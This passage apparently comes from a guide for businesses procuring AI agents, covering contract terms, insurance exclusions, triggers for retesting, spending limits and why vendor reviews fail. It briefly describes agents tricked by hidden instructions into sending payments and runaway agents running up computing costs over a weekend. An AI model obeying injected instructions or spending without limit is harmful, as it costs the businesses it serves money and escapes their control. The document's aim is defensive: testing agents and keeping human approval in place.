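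Trade associations can ask for things that no member could get alone, as customers did when they objected together to Anthropic's retention rule. An association of property managers could draft one page of contract clauses for AI agents that order repairs and publish a list of the vendors that accept it. This would cost each member very little, and vendors would get one request instead of 50 different ones.

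Buyers sometimes don't need to negotiate a term because the law already requires it. Under the EU's Data Act, Google Cloud gives customers with a billing address in the European Economic Area the right to move to another provider without a switching charge. Google assigns a support agent within 14 days, and the customer then has 30 days to start the move. The customer normally has another 30 days to complete it, though Google can extend this last stage to seven months. The right applies to customers of any size, but not to previews.

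If none of this works, the buyer can still limit what the agent is used for. The buyer needs far fewer promises from the vendor if the agent only drafts repair orders.

### Insurance

An existing insurance policy may not cover what the contract leaves out. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks more widely. Each insurer decides whether to use such exclusions, so two companies with similar agents may have quite different cover.

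An older policy's definitions can also leave a loss uncovered. Fraud insurance often covers the loss when a criminal tricks an employee into sending money. If a hidden instruction tricks an agent into doing the same, the insurer may argue that no employee was deceived. The buyer should describe the agent to its broker, including the payments the agent can make, and ask for a written answer on whether the policy covers this case.

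A few insurers sell cover specifically for agents, and some tie it to technical tests, as the company behind the AIUC-1 standard does. Any insurer may also set conditions, such as human approval above a certain amount. A manager who switches off the approvals to save time could void the policy without knowing it, so whoever controls that setting needs a copy of the conditions.

### What should trigger a new check

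| Trigger | Test | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Repeat the acceptance test and the simulated attacks | Stay on the old version, or require human approval until the new one passes |
| Changed safety framework | Read the marked-up changes for who can stop a release and what outsiders review | Usually none; if the lab dropped a safeguard without a reason, check more of the agent's work |
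| Disclosed incident | Ask the vendor whether the agent uses the affected model or service; try to reproduce the fault with invented accounts | Withdraw the affected permission, or change the agent's passwords |
| New agent feature in existing software | Find out what it can change, what it reads and which contract covers it | Leave it off until someone has reviewed it |
| Changed contract terms | Compare the new terms with the clauses the buyer relied on | Object, renegotiate or leave before the deadline |

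A retest takes much less time than the first test because the buyer already knows the right answers. The company with the refund agent needed 83 hours to check 1,000 complaints. When the model changes, it can run the same complaints again and have a computer pick out the decisions that differ from the agreed ones. If there are 40, checking them at five minutes each takes a little over three hours. The company should also add about 100 recent complaints, because a vendor may have tuned the agent to the old ones. Checking these takes another eight hours.

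The fourth trigger is the easiest to miss because nobody has to buy anything. Google Cloud's terms let users of Gemini Enterprise, its product for office agents, access Project Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser. Google classifies Mariner as an "Additional Product", so the customer's use of it falls under Google's general terms of service. An administrator who knows about Mariner can disable it.

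Terms change often enough that someone should be responsible for tracking them. ConductAtlas recorded changes to OpenAI's service terms on June 2, June 13 and September 11, before the update in November. Google Cloud keeps a dated list of changes, which had four entries between May 29 and July 29. Anthropic will email customers who sign up for notices. Notices should go to a shared mailbox, because an employee on a two-week holiday could miss OpenAI's entire five-day window. Most changes will be irrelevant, and reading them takes a few minutes.

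### What controls buyers have

Buyers' own controls are often incomplete. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises. To control agent spending, 30% relied on limits built into the platform, 25% had built their own software to intercept a runaway agent, and about a quarter sent work to cheaper models. The remaining 21% only looked at records afterwards, so they could not stop an agent while it was spending.

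Among companies with at least 10,000 employees, 18% had only this after-the-fact monitoring, compared with 23% of smaller ones, a gap that could easily be chance in a survey this small. Even if the 107 were a random sample, the true figure for all enterprises could range from about 14% to 30%.

The survey covers the cost of running agents, not the payments that agents make to other people, and a company might control one but neglect the other. Suppose an agent gets stuck at 6 p.m. on Friday and uses $40 of computing an hour. By 9 a.m. on Monday it will have spent $2,520, and 50 copies will have spent $126,000. An employee who reads the logs on Monday will learn what happened, but a daily spending limit would have prevented most of the expense.

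A spending limit built into the vendor's platform is much better than none, but the buyer should test it by setting it to $5 and giving the agent a long task. Some systems may only send a warning when they reach the limit.

### How reviews fail

Some companies review an agent once and file the result. In VentureBeat's survey, 67% of enterprises planned to change the platform that coordinates their agents within a year, and 64% were already using three such platforms. A year-old review may describe software that the company no longer runs. Putting a date and a model version on the first page of every review at least makes it obvious when a review is out of date.

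Some buyers review the terms for the wrong product. Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms for the Business Edition do not apply to the Standard Edition, which has its own contract. A company's lawyers could approve one edition while a branch office signs up for the other with a credit card. Personal accounts cause the same problem. An employee who runs Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, on a personal Pro plan is covered by Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), even if the company has negotiated its own agreement. The reviewer should identify the account staff will use, then check the contract that governs it.

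The hardest problem to fix is a review in which nobody has the authority to reject the agent. By the time the reviewer finds that the property company's agent obeys hidden instructions, the operations director may have announced the launch and reassigned the staff who used to order repairs. The reviewer can write a warning, but the process allows the director to go ahead anyway.

A company can look for this problem in its own records. If one supplier in ten is bad, the chance that 40 in a row are all good is about 1.5%. So if a company has reviewed 40 suppliers without refusing any or imposing any conditions, its reviewers are probably missing problems or its managers are ignoring them.

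Before the review starts, the company should name someone who can refuse to approve the agent and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. That person may still approve an agent with known faults, since some are worth tolerating, but should sign a note listing them. The security team can withhold the agent's passwords until the note is signed and set them to expire after a year, with a month's warning, so that the agent stops working unless someone reviews it again.
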